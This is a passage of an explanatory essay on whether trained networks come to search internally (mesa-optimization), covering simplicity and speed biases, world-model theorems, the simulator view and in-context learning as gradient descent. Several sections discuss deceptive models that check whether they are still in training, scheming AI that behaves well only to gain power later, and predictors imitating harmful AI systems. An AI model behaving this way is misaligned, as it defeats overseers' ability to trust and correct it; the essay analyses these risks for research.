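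The winners of the SHA-256 string game also look random, even though a few lines of code can work them out. The experiments found a bias towards functions whose outputs look regular, but the outputs of functions that require search often look irregular. Where they do, the bias could make a searching network less likely.

Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar results with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function. A formula has no loops, so a repeated operation has to be written out each time, as in a feed-forward network. The result for formula size therefore fits the 3,200-bit figure for the maze solver better than the 500-bit one.

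### Speed bias and minimal circuits

A speed bias, which favours solutions with few computation steps, should instead discourage search, because comparing routes takes more steps than looking up a memorized turn. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out during training over optimization by the network itself. They also conjectured, while calling the idea speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

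A circuit has no loops, so each further step of computation requires more gates. Feed-forward networks need more weights for each further step in much the same way, so a preference for short descriptions also penalizes long computations in these networks. Simplicity bias and speed bias conflict only when a network can run the same weights repeatedly.

Later in 2019, Hubinger gave a reason to doubt that speed bias makes networks safe. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* he asked whether a strong enough penalty on computation time would prevent deception, in which a model appears to serve the training objective while pursuing something else. One might hope so, because a deceptive model needs extra time to check whether it is still in training.

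Hubinger's argument depends on tasks that involve learning, such as "classify this image according to these labelled examples". For a few such tasks, the smallest circuit would probably be a lookup table. The table grows with the number of tasks, and at some point a circuit that runs a learning algorithm on the examples becomes smaller than the table. That circuit searches for a good model and then applies it. The search need not select models for speed, so it may find one that behaves deceptively on some task. Hubinger then shows how to combine all the tasks into one, for which the smallest circuit is also deceptive.

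If he is right about these tasks, their smallest circuits would search, and the 2019 paper's conjecture fails for them. But the claim that small circuits search depends on the informal argument about lookup tables, not on the proof. As one commenter noticed, the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. It assumes only that the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on at least one of them, and shows that there is then a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

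Another reader was unconvinced, arguing that people use machine learning for problems such as image recognition because they can't write down a direct solution, but that a direct solution would be faster. The fastest program might identify the task and apply a stored policy. Hubinger replied that a circuit's size includes its width, so a giant lookup table would be at a disadvantage. He added that for finding the lowest point of any function in a large enough set of bowl-shaped functions, it seems hard to do better than gradient descent, which is a search. The reader agreed that a lookup table would not work for an infinite set of inputs, but still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics.

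### The dispute over counting arguments

Some simplicity arguments also rely on counting. In his essay, for example, Hubinger reasons that most possible objectives, especially very simple ones, differ from the intended one, so the simplest program that solves a complex task is unlikely to have the intended objective.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this style of argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their main target was the claim that training will probably produce a scheming AI, one that behaves well in training only to gain power later, because so many possible goals would lead to scheming. They pointed out that the same reasoning implies that neural networks should fail on new data, since the vast majority of functions that fit the training data do, yet networks generally do much better. In the experiment with 2⁶⁴ possible functions, for example,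 almost all of those functions fail the test, but trained networks still find good ones. Similarly, the number of possible mesa-optimizers is weak evidence of how likely training is to produce one.

They also objected to the idea, common in simplicity arguments, that a network has a separate "goal slot" that training fills with a simple goal. They argued that such a slot would take a lot of resources to maintain. If so, this directly challenges mesa-optimization in the strict sense, which requires an explicitly represented objective.

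Hubinger replied that the argument should count the ways of implementing functions, such as programs or weight settings, rather than the functions themselves. A simple solution fixes only some of the weights and leaves the rest free, so far more settings produce it. With this way of counting, the argument correctly predicts that networks will do well on new data. The comparison between gradient descent and random sampling supports him on this point, because training found the functions produced by the largest share of possible weight settings.

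Extending Hubinger's reply to mesa-optimization requires knowing whether networks that search occupy more of parameter space than heuristic networks that perform equally well. The experiments on simplicity bias cannot answer this, because they do not distinguish between algorithms with the same outputs. Hubinger's reply therefore justifies the use of counting arguments, but it does not show that searching networks occupy more of the space, as a counting argument for search would require.

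### Simplicity in four kinds of network

The argument is weakest for a simple classifier. If the classifier receives only summary numbers about a maze, a threshold on one or two of them may fit most of the labels and take only a few dozen bits to specify. A search would have no long list of answers to compress. Training may also favour a simpler rule over a more accurate one, as it did in the networks that reached only 95 per cent accuracy.

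Convolutional networks reuse each filter across the whole image, so an operation that takes 100 bits to describe still takes 100 bits when the network performs it in 10,000 places. But each layer normally has its own filters, so repeating an operation from layer to layer requires new copies, which is a serious obstacle to tracing a path. If the procedure that marks open squares next to marked ones advances one square per round, it needs at least 99 rounds to cross a 100 by 100 grid. A standard network would have to learn each round separately, whereas judging the grid by its density takes a single short rule. This may help to explain why the network in the percolation experiment relied on density.

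A language model also saves description length by reusing the same weights at every token, but it applies them in parallel. If its input lists ten possible routes, one stored procedure could score all ten at once. Improving one route ten times in a row within a single pass would take ten copies of the improvement procedure in successive layers. In this respect, the design favours comparing many candidates over refining one. This limit doesn't apply across passes when the model generates text, because the whole network then runs in a loop, once for each new token.

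Language models also train on enormous amounts of text. Under the formula of Marty and colleagues, a large *N* justifies a long description if it improves prediction, so training could favour even a search with many copied steps. The researchers also suggest that pretraining, the initial phase of training on broad data, reduces the number of additional bits needed for complex solutions to later tasks. A model that has already learned from text how mazes and moves work might need relatively few more bits to search for a route.

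The case for search is strongest for a recurrent agent. It uses the same weights at every time step, so it can store a loop once and run it as many times as time allows. In the maze example, search then takes 500 bits to describe and becomes the shorter solution at 13 mazes instead of 81. How much this favours search depends on the reward. If the agent earns less the longer it takes, it is also under a speed bias, which favours quick heuristics over pausing to plan. If it only has to get out eventually, following the left-hand wall still has a shorter description than search.

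## What labels, text prediction and reward each demand

The training objective determines which solutions are good, while variety and simplicity influence which of the good ones training finds. Classifiers, text predictors and reinforcement learning agents have different objectives, and the most important difference is whether an output can have later consequences that are also scored.

### Three objectives

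Simple classifiers and image networks usually train on log loss. The network gives each possible label a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 0.8 for the correct label costs 0.32 bits and a probability of 0.1 costs 3.32 bits. If *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the network gives to label *y* for input *x*, training minimizes the expected loss

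E[ −log *p*(*y* | *x*) ]

Under this formula, the network labels one maze, incurs a loss, and gets another maze that doesn't depend on its answer. The network may still have to look ahead to match a label, even though it answers only once. For example, an expert may have analysed a chess position at length before labelling it with the best move.

For text prediction, the loss is a sum over all the tokens *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on in a text:

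E[ −Σₜ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁) ]

In teacher forcing, the network predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, never from its own predictions. If it gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and the recorded move is "right", the loss is high, and the network then predicts the following move with "right" in its input.

In most language models, later positions can use what the network computed at earlier ones, so computation at one position can improve later predictions. Suppose a text describes a maze and then a walk through it. Locating the exit while reading the description may not help to predict the rest of the description, but it can help to predict the walk. Gradient descent lowers the total loss across the text, so it can strengthen the early computation because of this later benefit. The network's predictions do not change the text it is trained on, so predicting "left" does not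 make the walker go left.

In reinforcement learning, the usual base objective is the expected return, which training maximizes:

E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ]

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The objective is also a sum over steps, but each action affects which state the agent reaches next and therefore which rewards it can still earn. The agent's behaviour also determines what data it trains on.

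### One choice at a junction

Suppose that going left at a junction gives an immediate reward of 1, while going right gives a reward of 10 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the best agent always goes right. With a discount factor below 0.1, left would be worth more. Reward training therefore requires foresight only if the discount factor gives later rewards enough weight.

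Now suppose a predictor trains on records of people at this junction, 70 per cent of whom went left. If it gives "left" a probability of *q*, its expected loss is

−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when 0.7/*q* equals 0.3/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.7 and a loss of 0.88 bits. A predictor that gave "right" a probability of 0.9 because right brings more reward would have a loss of 2.37 bits.

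| Base objective | Best output at the junction | Can outputs change later training inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on labels that name the better direction | "Right", with probability 1 | No |
| Log loss on records of what people did | "Left" 0.7, "right" 0.3 | No |
| Expected return with a discount factor of 0.9 | Go right | Yes |

The first two rows use the same kind of loss, and a classifier would also have to output 0.7 if its labels recorded people's choices. The amount of planning needed for prediction therefore depends on how the labels or texts were produced.

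### Different algorithms with the same score

None of these objectives determines how a network arrives at its output. An agent can earn the full 9 by following a stored rule to go right at this junction, by storing the two values and picking the larger, or by simulating both directions and adding up the discounted rewards. A predictor can output 0.7 because it has stored the frequency, or because it simulates a population of walkers in which 70 per cent care only about immediate rewards.

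Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent whose designers built a tree search into its estimates of how good each action is. They suggest that an ordinary agent of this type could learn a similar algorithm by itself if its network were flexible enough.

The algorithms in the junction example can make different choices when the rewards change. If going right yields a reward of only 0.5 one step later, its discounted value is 0.45. The stored rule still goes right, while the simulation switches to left. Training on varied rewards would eliminate the stored rule, but it wouldn't necessarily produce a simulation, because an algorithm could make the same choices by going right whenever the delayed reward exceeds about 1.11.

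Teacher forcing can make planning less valuable. For example, a recorded route of 20 moves might start with a choice between two corridors that don't branch. A predictor that doesn't know which corridor leads to the exit gives each a probability of 0.5. Once the true first move is in the input, it can get the other 19 right by following the corridor, so its loss on the whole route is one bit. Planning would remove that loss, but the network would have to trace a corridor to its end before making the first prediction. Researchers have tested this difficulty by training networks on small graphs.

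A reinforcement learning agent that cannot turn back loses more by guessing at the junction than the predictor does, because it reaches the exit only half the time and so loses half its expected reward. But a reward that arrives only at the exit gives the agent little guidance early in training, whereas the predictor gets feedback on every move.

### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of how its environment works (a world model).

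The term "world model" has many uses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators as examples, and adds that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a world model. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates, with limited error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

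The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities stay the same over time, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent observes the full state and does not choose its actions at random.
- The agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of conditions to meet now, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of conditions in the longest sequence.
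- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is the failure rate.

Under these assumptions, the agent's choices alone are enough to estimate the probability *P* of any transition with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a lever opens a gate 80 per cent of the time, the error in this probability is at most 0.19 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at a goal depth of 11, and at most 0.06 at a depth of 101. The error is also at most 0.06 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 if it can handle goals of depth 1,001. For rare transitions, the error can still be large relative to the probability, so the agent may know little about them.

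The proof has the agent choose between two bets. Suppose a gate opens on 80 per cent of pulls, and the agent presses button A to bet that it will open at most seven times in ten pulls, or button B to bet on more than seven. The chance of more than seven is 0.68, so a good agent presses B. If the limit rises to eight, the chance of staying within it is 0.62, so a good agent switches to A. A switch at eight out of ten indicates a probability of about 80 per cent. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

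Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as agents learned to handle deeper goals. In practice, then, the procedure may work even when an agent is not equally competent at all goals, at least in environments this small.

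### World models without search

An agent can satisfy the theorem without searching. The theorem applies to any sufficiently competent policy, whatever its architecture, including a table that lists an action for every combination of goal and history. An agent using such a table looks up its action without comparing alternatives. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. "Contain" would be more accurate than "need" in their paper's original title, *General agents need world models* (2025).

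The theorem's proof requires competence on only *n* well-chosen goals, few enough for an agent to memorize its answers, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the kind of generality that would rule out memorization. An agent that could handle every goal would need a more compact method, because a complete table would be impossibly large. In the test environment, 20 states and five actions make 100 state-action pairs, and a one-step goal can specify any set of them, which gives about 10³⁰ possible sets.

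Even a compact method need not involve planning routes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the whole state. In the proof, an agent can do as well as possible by choosing its first action carefully and then moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually have pulled the lever ten times. The agent must work out which bet is more likely to succeed, but it never has to find an efficient path to the lever.

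Cifuentes points out that a time penalty might make the theorem false. This matters for mesa-optimization because a time penalty is also one of the main reasons for an agent to plan its route. He also notes that the result can fail when goals refer to the agent's observations instead of the true state. If every state looks the same, an agent can achieve such goals perfectly without knowing anything about the underlying world.

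Assuming uniform competence is also a problem. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that are suboptimal, do not act randomly and look only at the current state. It proves that for any such agent and any failure rate below 1, the agent exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The paper instead assesses one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. If an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on such goals at depth 101, the error for the lever is at most 0.026, compared with 0.06 in the original theorem. The procedure requires the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's model of a known environment but can't discover the dynamics of an unknown one.

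On this account, an agent may have an accurate model of the transitions its tasks depend on and a completely wrong model of others. For example, a maze agent's model might capture exactly how the gates on its usual routes behave but contain no information about other gates.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing an agent that chooses optimally for goals that concern only the immediate result of its next action, whatever the probability of a given transition. Its choices therefore reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. A classifier is short-sighted in a similar sense, because its objective concerns only a single answer.

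Text predictors are not covered either, because they are not trained to achieve goals supplied to them. But minimizing their loss can require a world model more directly. If the training texts record many pulls of the lever, and the gate opens after 80 per cent of those pulls, the best prediction gives "opens" a probability of 0.8. The predictor learns this transition probability without having to choose whether to pull the lever.

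World models affect the likelihood of search, because predicting where routes lead is a part of search that is useful on its own. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective without further experience. Training on many multi-step goals may therefore bring a network closer to mesa-optimization, but the theorem doesn't establish whether training adds the other parts of search.

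### Does prediction favour search?

One contributor to an online alignment forum argues that supervised training on independent examples favours mesa-optimization only weakly, as long as the data does not require the network to model agents. Search may still outperform brittle heuristics because it is a general method. A supervised network cannot choose its examples, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can, for instance, avoid a part of a maze where it usually fails, so training can reward the agent for steering consistently towards situations it handles well.

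This is a good reason to expect more goal-directed behaviour from reinforcement learning, but a weaker reason to expect search, because a simple habit of turning away from difficult corridors would bring the same benefit. The exception for modelling agents is also large, since people wrote most of the text that language models learn from.

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that modelling people might lead to mesa-optimization. People often choose actions by weighing the results, so a system that reasons about people will probably have to reason about optimization. It could then use the same machinery to do its own optimizing. They also suggest that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgement, including internal motives for preferring one decision to another. This could apply even to tasks that never mention people, because knowing how people think helps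 predict any data they produce.

A variation on the junction example shows how much such modelling could reduce a predictor's loss. Suppose right is the better choice in half the records and left in the other half, and people choose the better direction 90 per cent of the time. "Left" and "right" are then equally common, so a predictor that uses only their overall frequencies has an average loss of one bit per choice. A predictor that models what the walkers want well enough to identify the better direction, and gives that direction a probability of 0.9, has an average loss of 0.47 bits.

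Still, the predictor only has to reproduce as much planning as the data contains. When people look one step ahead, a threshold on the delayed payment may be enough to predict their choices. Predicting the moves in expert chess games well might take a deep search, but the predictor would also have to anticipate the experts' habits and mistakes.

Hubinger has taken the stronger position in forum discussions that language modelling meets all the conditions for producing mesa-optimizers. He argues that predicting what someone will write next can require working out from the earlier text what they are trying to do. Gradient descent cannot do this for the network, because it adjusts the weights only after the network has made its prediction, so the network has to work it out while processing the text.

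Another participant accepted that the network must learn in this everyday sense, but doubted that it must contain a learning algorithm of the kind used in reinforcement learning. A third compared the way trained agents adapt to the way a program playing the video game Pong checks the ball's position before moving. The program's action depends on new information, yet nobody would take this as evidence of an internal search. The timing argument establishes that some of the work has to happen as the network runs, but not whether that work includes comparing alternatives. Researchers have begun to investigate that question by measuring planning inside language models.

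### Predictors as simulators

According to the simulator view, a language model can imitate agents that pursue goals without having those goals itself, just as the laws of physics govern how a mouse looks for food without having the goal of finding it. A predictor can continue the plans of a story's hero and its villain equally well, and it can predict that either plan fails. At the junction, it gives "left" a probability of 0.7 even though going right would serve the walker better.

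Teacher forcing provides the best support for this view. In training, a predictor's outputs never affect the text, so training never rewards it for making future texts easier to predict. A predictor that had low loss as its goal might try to do this. The blog post *janus simulators*, named after the pseudonymous writer who proposed the view, gives the example of predicting the contents of a manuscript in Oxford. A person with this task might call the librarian and ask. A GPT model, one of OpenAI's text predictors, would not attempt this, even if it could explain how to make the call.

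The view assumes that the network has learned only to predict. Its proponents acknowledge this assumption, and log loss alone cannot guarantee that it holds. A network with another mesa-objective could predict equally well throughout training if that served its objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which develops the idea of language models as predictors of the world, therefore treats it as a separate risk that an apparent predictor is really a deceptive agent.

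The simulator view is also compatible with search. To predict an expert's next chess move, a network might compare several moves and score them by the expert's aims. This would be a real internal search with an explicit objective, and it would meet much of the 2019 definition, although the network would use the result only to set probabilities and not to win the game. Whether the network should count as a mesa-optimizer depends on whether the internal score has to select the network's own output, or whether selecting the predicted person's move is enough.

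A simulated agent can be dangerous even if the predictor does not share its goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses using a predictor by giving it a context in which the desired text would likely appear. More ambitious requests require less likely contexts, which increases the risk that the predicted text comes from a harmful source. For example, if the context implies that someone has solved a problem far beyond current human ability, the most likely author may be a powerful AI system with its own goals. A more accurate predictor would then imitate that system more faithfully.

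When developers train a language model with rewards for text it has generated, each token it chooses becomes part of its later input, so training now scores the consequences of its choices. An early token can be worth choosing because it makes a good ending more likely, even if people would rarely write it, just as going right at the junction is worthwhile although most people go left. The forum contributor who expected only weak pressure towards mesa-optimization from supervised learning expects significant pressure at this stage, because reinforcement learning starts from the many heuristics the network has already learned.

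## Training experiments on learning from examples in the input

A language model that reads "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →" will probably continue with 6, although its weights do not change while it reads. This is in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task from examples in its input. Some researchers claim that networks do this by running gradient descent internally, which would make the networks mesa-optimizers. The claim is easiest to check in small networks trained on regression, the task of fitting a formula to pairs of numbers.

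### A gradient step made of attention

Most language models are transformers, which are built around attention layers. At each position, an attention layer computes a query and compares it with a key from every earlier position. It then adds up values from those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. Standard transformers use a step called softmax to convert the matches into positive weights that sum to 1. Linear attention skips this step and multiplies each value by the product of its key and the query.

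Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. To fit a line *y* = *wx* by gradient descent, start with *w* = 0 and take half the sum of the squared errors as the loss:

*L*(*w*) = ½(2 − *w*)² + ½(4 − 2*w*)²

At *w* = 0, the gradient of this loss is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves *w* to 1, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 3. With a rate of 0.2, *w* becomes 2 and the prediction is 6, which is correct.

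Linear attention gives the same numbers without ever storing *w*. Let each example's *x* be the key and its *y* the value, and let the query be 3. The attention sum is then

2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = 30

and multiplying it by 0.1 or 0.2 gives 3 or 6. Both methods add up the same products of *y*, *x* and the query, in a different order. The learning rate is just a constant in the layer's weights. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a general version of this construction, in which the inputs and outputs can be lists of numbers.

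Additional layers can take more steps. At a rate of 0.1, each step halves the remaining error in this example, so the second and third predictions are 4.5 and 5.25. A rate of 0.2 reaches the correct answer in one step only because it equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared inputs, 1² + 2² = 5. If the input also contained the pair (3, 6), one step at that rate would overshoot to *w* = 5.6 and predict 16.8.

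Preconditioning avoids this problem by rescaling the query to suit the data. Dividing the query, 3, by the sum of squares, 5, gives 0.6, and a step with a rate of 1 then predicts 10 × 0.6 = 6. With the third pair, the sum of squares is 14 and the prediction is 28 × 3/14, which is again 6.

### What training finds

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. According to the review in *Context Collapse* (2026), the paper showed that a simplified linear transformer trained on regression performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent when its weights are optimal.

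Training on regression problems more or less directly rewards learning a regression algorithm. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues instead trained networks to predict the next token in a sequence. Each token was a list of numbers, made by multiplying the previous token by a matrix and adding noise. Every sequence had its own random matrix, so to predict well, a network had to estimate the matrix from the sequence so far rather than memorize one.

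A single layer of linear attention learned to perform one step of gradient descent almost exactly. The algorithm's structure was visible in the layer's weights, and its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best possible learning rate and starting point. This is unusually direct evidence, although the researchers made the task easier by supplying inputs that already paired each observation with the previous one.

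Deeper networks are harder to interpret. In a six-layer linear network, von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head (one of the units in an attention layer) with 16 and lose almost no accuracy, but they still found the resulting formula difficult to interpret as mesa-optimization. However, the network performed almost exactly as well as six steps of an algorithm that improves its preconditioning layer by layer. They had tuned this algorithm to perform well, not to match the network.

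Standard transformers gave similar results. The first layer learned to combine each observation with the previous one, in effect producing the training pairs for a regression. As the sequence got longer, the prediction error of a seven-layer model fell in almost the same way as that of seven steps of the algorithm. Probes could read the next observation more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones, as expected if the network were improving an estimate step by step. The match in performance is stronger evidence than the probe results, because probes alone do not show what information a network uses.

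von Oswald and colleagues present their networks as a concrete toy model of mesa-optimization and say that more work is needed outside such controlled settings. The abstract of a workshop version was bolder. It hypothesized that transformers perform so well in general because their architecture is biased towards mesa-optimization, which is far more than experiments on artificial sequences could establish.

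Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, worked out when training produces the one-step algorithm. They assumed a single linear attention layer whose weights start in a particular diagonal pattern, sequences without noise, and matrices that rotate each coordinate separately. Under these assumptions, training provably converges to one step of gradient descent if the distribution of each sequence's first token meets a certain condition. For example, the condition holds when the token's coordinates are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero.

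The resulting algorithm may still predict badly. Zheng and colleagues prove that it recovers the true sequence only under a stronger condition, which a standard normal distribution does not meet. The worked example suggests that this is because a fixed learning rate cannot suit inputs of every size. When the first condition fails, the trained layer generally does not perform plain gradient descent. Whether the network learns this algorithm therefore depends on details of the training data, even though it is one of the simplest networks that could learn it.

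### Doubts about pretrained language models

Language models learn from ordinary text, not from long series of regression problems. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that earlier work had shown only that some weights make a transformer imitate gradient descent, not that real language models have such weights. In LLaMA-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model, the hand-made construction would require more than 99.99 per cent of the weights that compute keys and queries to be zero. The model's actual weights were far less sparse, even counting small values as zeros.

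They also gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of a task in its prompt, such as sorting news stories by topic, and compared its behaviour with that of copies trained on the same examples by gradient descent. The ten most probable tokens under the two methods overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Training on eight news examples gave an accuracy of only 42 per cent, and it took many more examples to reach an accuracy comparable to that of in-context learning with a few.

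LLaMA-7B's answers changed considerably when the researchers shuffled the examples, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order. Two common variants of gradient descent, SGD and Adam, can depend on order, but shuffling changed their results less than it changed LLaMA-7B's.

These results make it unlikely that in-context learning is equivalent to training the whole model on the examples. They are weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small model hidden in the activations, because nobody knows where in LLaMA-7B to look for one. Shen and colleagues also retrained selected weights in single layers. This did not match in-context learning either, but they could not test every possible part of the network. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

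Later papers have extended the gradient-descent account to other small problems. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) applies it to classification, and *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) applies mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent, to mixtures of several hidden processes. But there is also new evidence against a close match between transformers and gradient descent, even for linear regression. Usman Anwar and colleagues looked for small changes to the input that cause large errors, as summarized in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026). Changes that caused large errors in one transformer often did not do so in classical regression algorithms, or even in another transformer trained from a different random start. Networks that agree on typical examples may therefore compute their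 answers in different ways.

### From memorizing to general learning

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks to find how many a network needs to see before it learns a general method. Each task was a fixed set of eight coefficients, and the network saw up to 16 noisy examples before predicting. The training coefficients came from a limited list, and the researchers then tested the network on coefficients that were not on it.

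They compared it with two ideal predictors. One memorizes the list and averages its entries, putting most of the weight on those that best fit the examples. The other uses ridge regression, which fits the examples directly while pulling the coefficients slightly towards zero.

A simpler case with one coefficient shows how much the two predictors can differ. Suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and 5, and the input again contains (1, 2) and (2, 4). Slope 1 fits these points much better than slope 5, so the memorizing predictor predicts about 3 for the query 3. At the noise level used in the experiment, ridge regression estimates a slope of 10/5.25, or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7. The memorizing predictor does better on tasks from the list, and ridge regression does better on new ones.

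With up to about 64 tasks, the trained networks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and with more tasks they moved towards ridge regression. Training on more examples of each task revealed a threshold at roughly 16,000 to 33,000 tasks. Below it, the extra examples made the networks more like the memorizing predictor, and above it, more like ridge regression. The result above the threshold is surprising because memorizing would still have given a lower training loss.

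The threshold depended on the set-up:

- For a smaller network, it was between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks.
- It roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. Covering the space of possible tasks would take exponentially more.
- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it but made predictions worse.
- Making the small network wider or deeper raised it, while widening the standard network had no effect.

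In classification, *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) describes a similar progression between three kinds of solution as the number of tasks or the size of the network changes. A network may memorize, identify which training task it faces, or learn new tasks from their examples. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found that networks trained on sequences from Markov chains, in which the current state sets the probabilities of the next, pass through distinct strategies during training. When trained on few chains, they end up inferring which chain produced the sequence and using its stored probabilities.

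Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain these shifts as a trade-off between fit and complexity. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better but has to store every task. Their formula for the logarithm of the odds that a network uses it is

γ*T*^(1−α) × Δ*L* − Δ*K*

Here *T* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is, and Δ*K* is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants γ and α describe how fast evidence builds up. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data, and fitted γ, α and the strength of the penalty to the networks' behaviour.

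Early in training, the penalty outweighs the difference in loss, so networks use the simpler, general method. As *T* grows, they shift towards memorizing. With illustrative values of γ = 1, α = 0.5, Δ*L* = 0.01 and Δ*K* = 10, the switch comes after a million steps. More tasks make memorizing more complex and reduce its advantage, because the list comes to resemble the full range of possible tasks. If Δ*K* doubles and Δ*L* halves, the switch comes after 16 million steps.

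The formula predicted the networks' outputs very well in experiments on regression, classification, and guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. For regression, it accounted for 97 per cent of the variation on average. Widening the layers weakened the complexity penalty, so larger networks memorized more.

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when networks train on many tasks. They found that networks trained on a balls-and-urns task still drifted slowly towards memorizing, so the apparent threshold may partly reflect limited training time. They say the drift could take too long to finish in practice if the two predictors become similar enough. Their account covers only settings with two main strategies, and they tested its predictions only on tasks from the training list.

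These experiments support the diversity argument's main prediction, because increasing the number of tasks while holding the design fixed made networks switch to a general method. They also support the simplicity argument, because networks favour the general method early in training for being shorter. But the later drift back to memorizing has no counterpart in the 2019 toy model, because the model's break-even number of instances does not depend on the length of training. A larger network should also have more room for a general algorithm, but it has more room for memorized answers too.

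The memorizing predictor compares alternatives by scoring every task on its list against the examples, whereas the general method, ridge regression, can be a direct calculation. It would therefore be a mistake to equate the general method with search and memorizing with heuristics. In this setting, greater diversity may even lead from something like search to a formula. The experiments compare only outputs, so they do not show whether the networks carry out either procedure internally.

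### Learning to learn from reward

Reinforcement learning experiments produced a similar effect years earlier. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) trained a recurrent network on many different problems. At each step, the network received its observation, its last action and the reward, and it kept its memory between episodes of the same problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusted the weights across problems. After training, the network could improve at a new problem by updating its memory while its weights stayed fixed. On small problems, it performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with proven guarantees, and the method also worked for navigating by sight.

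*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes the same effect and makes the stronger claim that the network's activity implements a complete reinforcement learning algorithm of its own. Because training has fitted this algorithm to a particular family of problems, it can explore differently and learn at a different rate from the algorithm that trained the weights.

Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist and one of the paper's authors, has since described such learning algorithms as emerging spontaneously when reinforcement learning trains a network with memory on a series of related tasks. His account started a dispute among alignment researchers. If he is right, mesa-optimization could be common, since many agents have memory and face varied tasks. Sceptics replied that a system can respond to new information without an internal learning algorithm, as a Pong program does.

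*Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) trained a similar recurrent network. One can describe the network as running its own reinforcement learning algorithm, or as following an ordinary policy for a partly observable environment, where the hidden part is which task it faces.

An agent may need only a simple rule to adapt. Suppose it chooses between two slot machines, one that pays out 90 per cent of the time and one that pays out 10 per cent, without knowing which is which. It stays after a win and switches after a loss. On average, it wins its first pull half the time. From the second pull on, it is at the better machine 90 per cent of the time and wins 82 per cent of its pulls. Its performance improves with experience, even though it never estimates or compares the machines' values.

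This rule would perform worse than the best human-designed algorithms, so the performance of Duan and colleagues' agents suggests that they learned something more sophisticated. An agent might, for instance, count wins and losses at each machine, but it could still use a learned formula to turn those counts into an action. Success on new problems supports the claim that training produced a general adaptive procedure, but researchers would need to look inside the network to establish that this procedure is an optimization algorithm.

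### Does in-context regression count?

The best argument for counting learning from examples in the input as mesa-optimization is that Hubinger and colleagues treat gradient descent as an optimizer. By their account, a network that runs gradient descent on a loss within its activations should be an optimizer too. It searches over settings of an internal model, and its mesa-objective is that model's error on the sequence so far.

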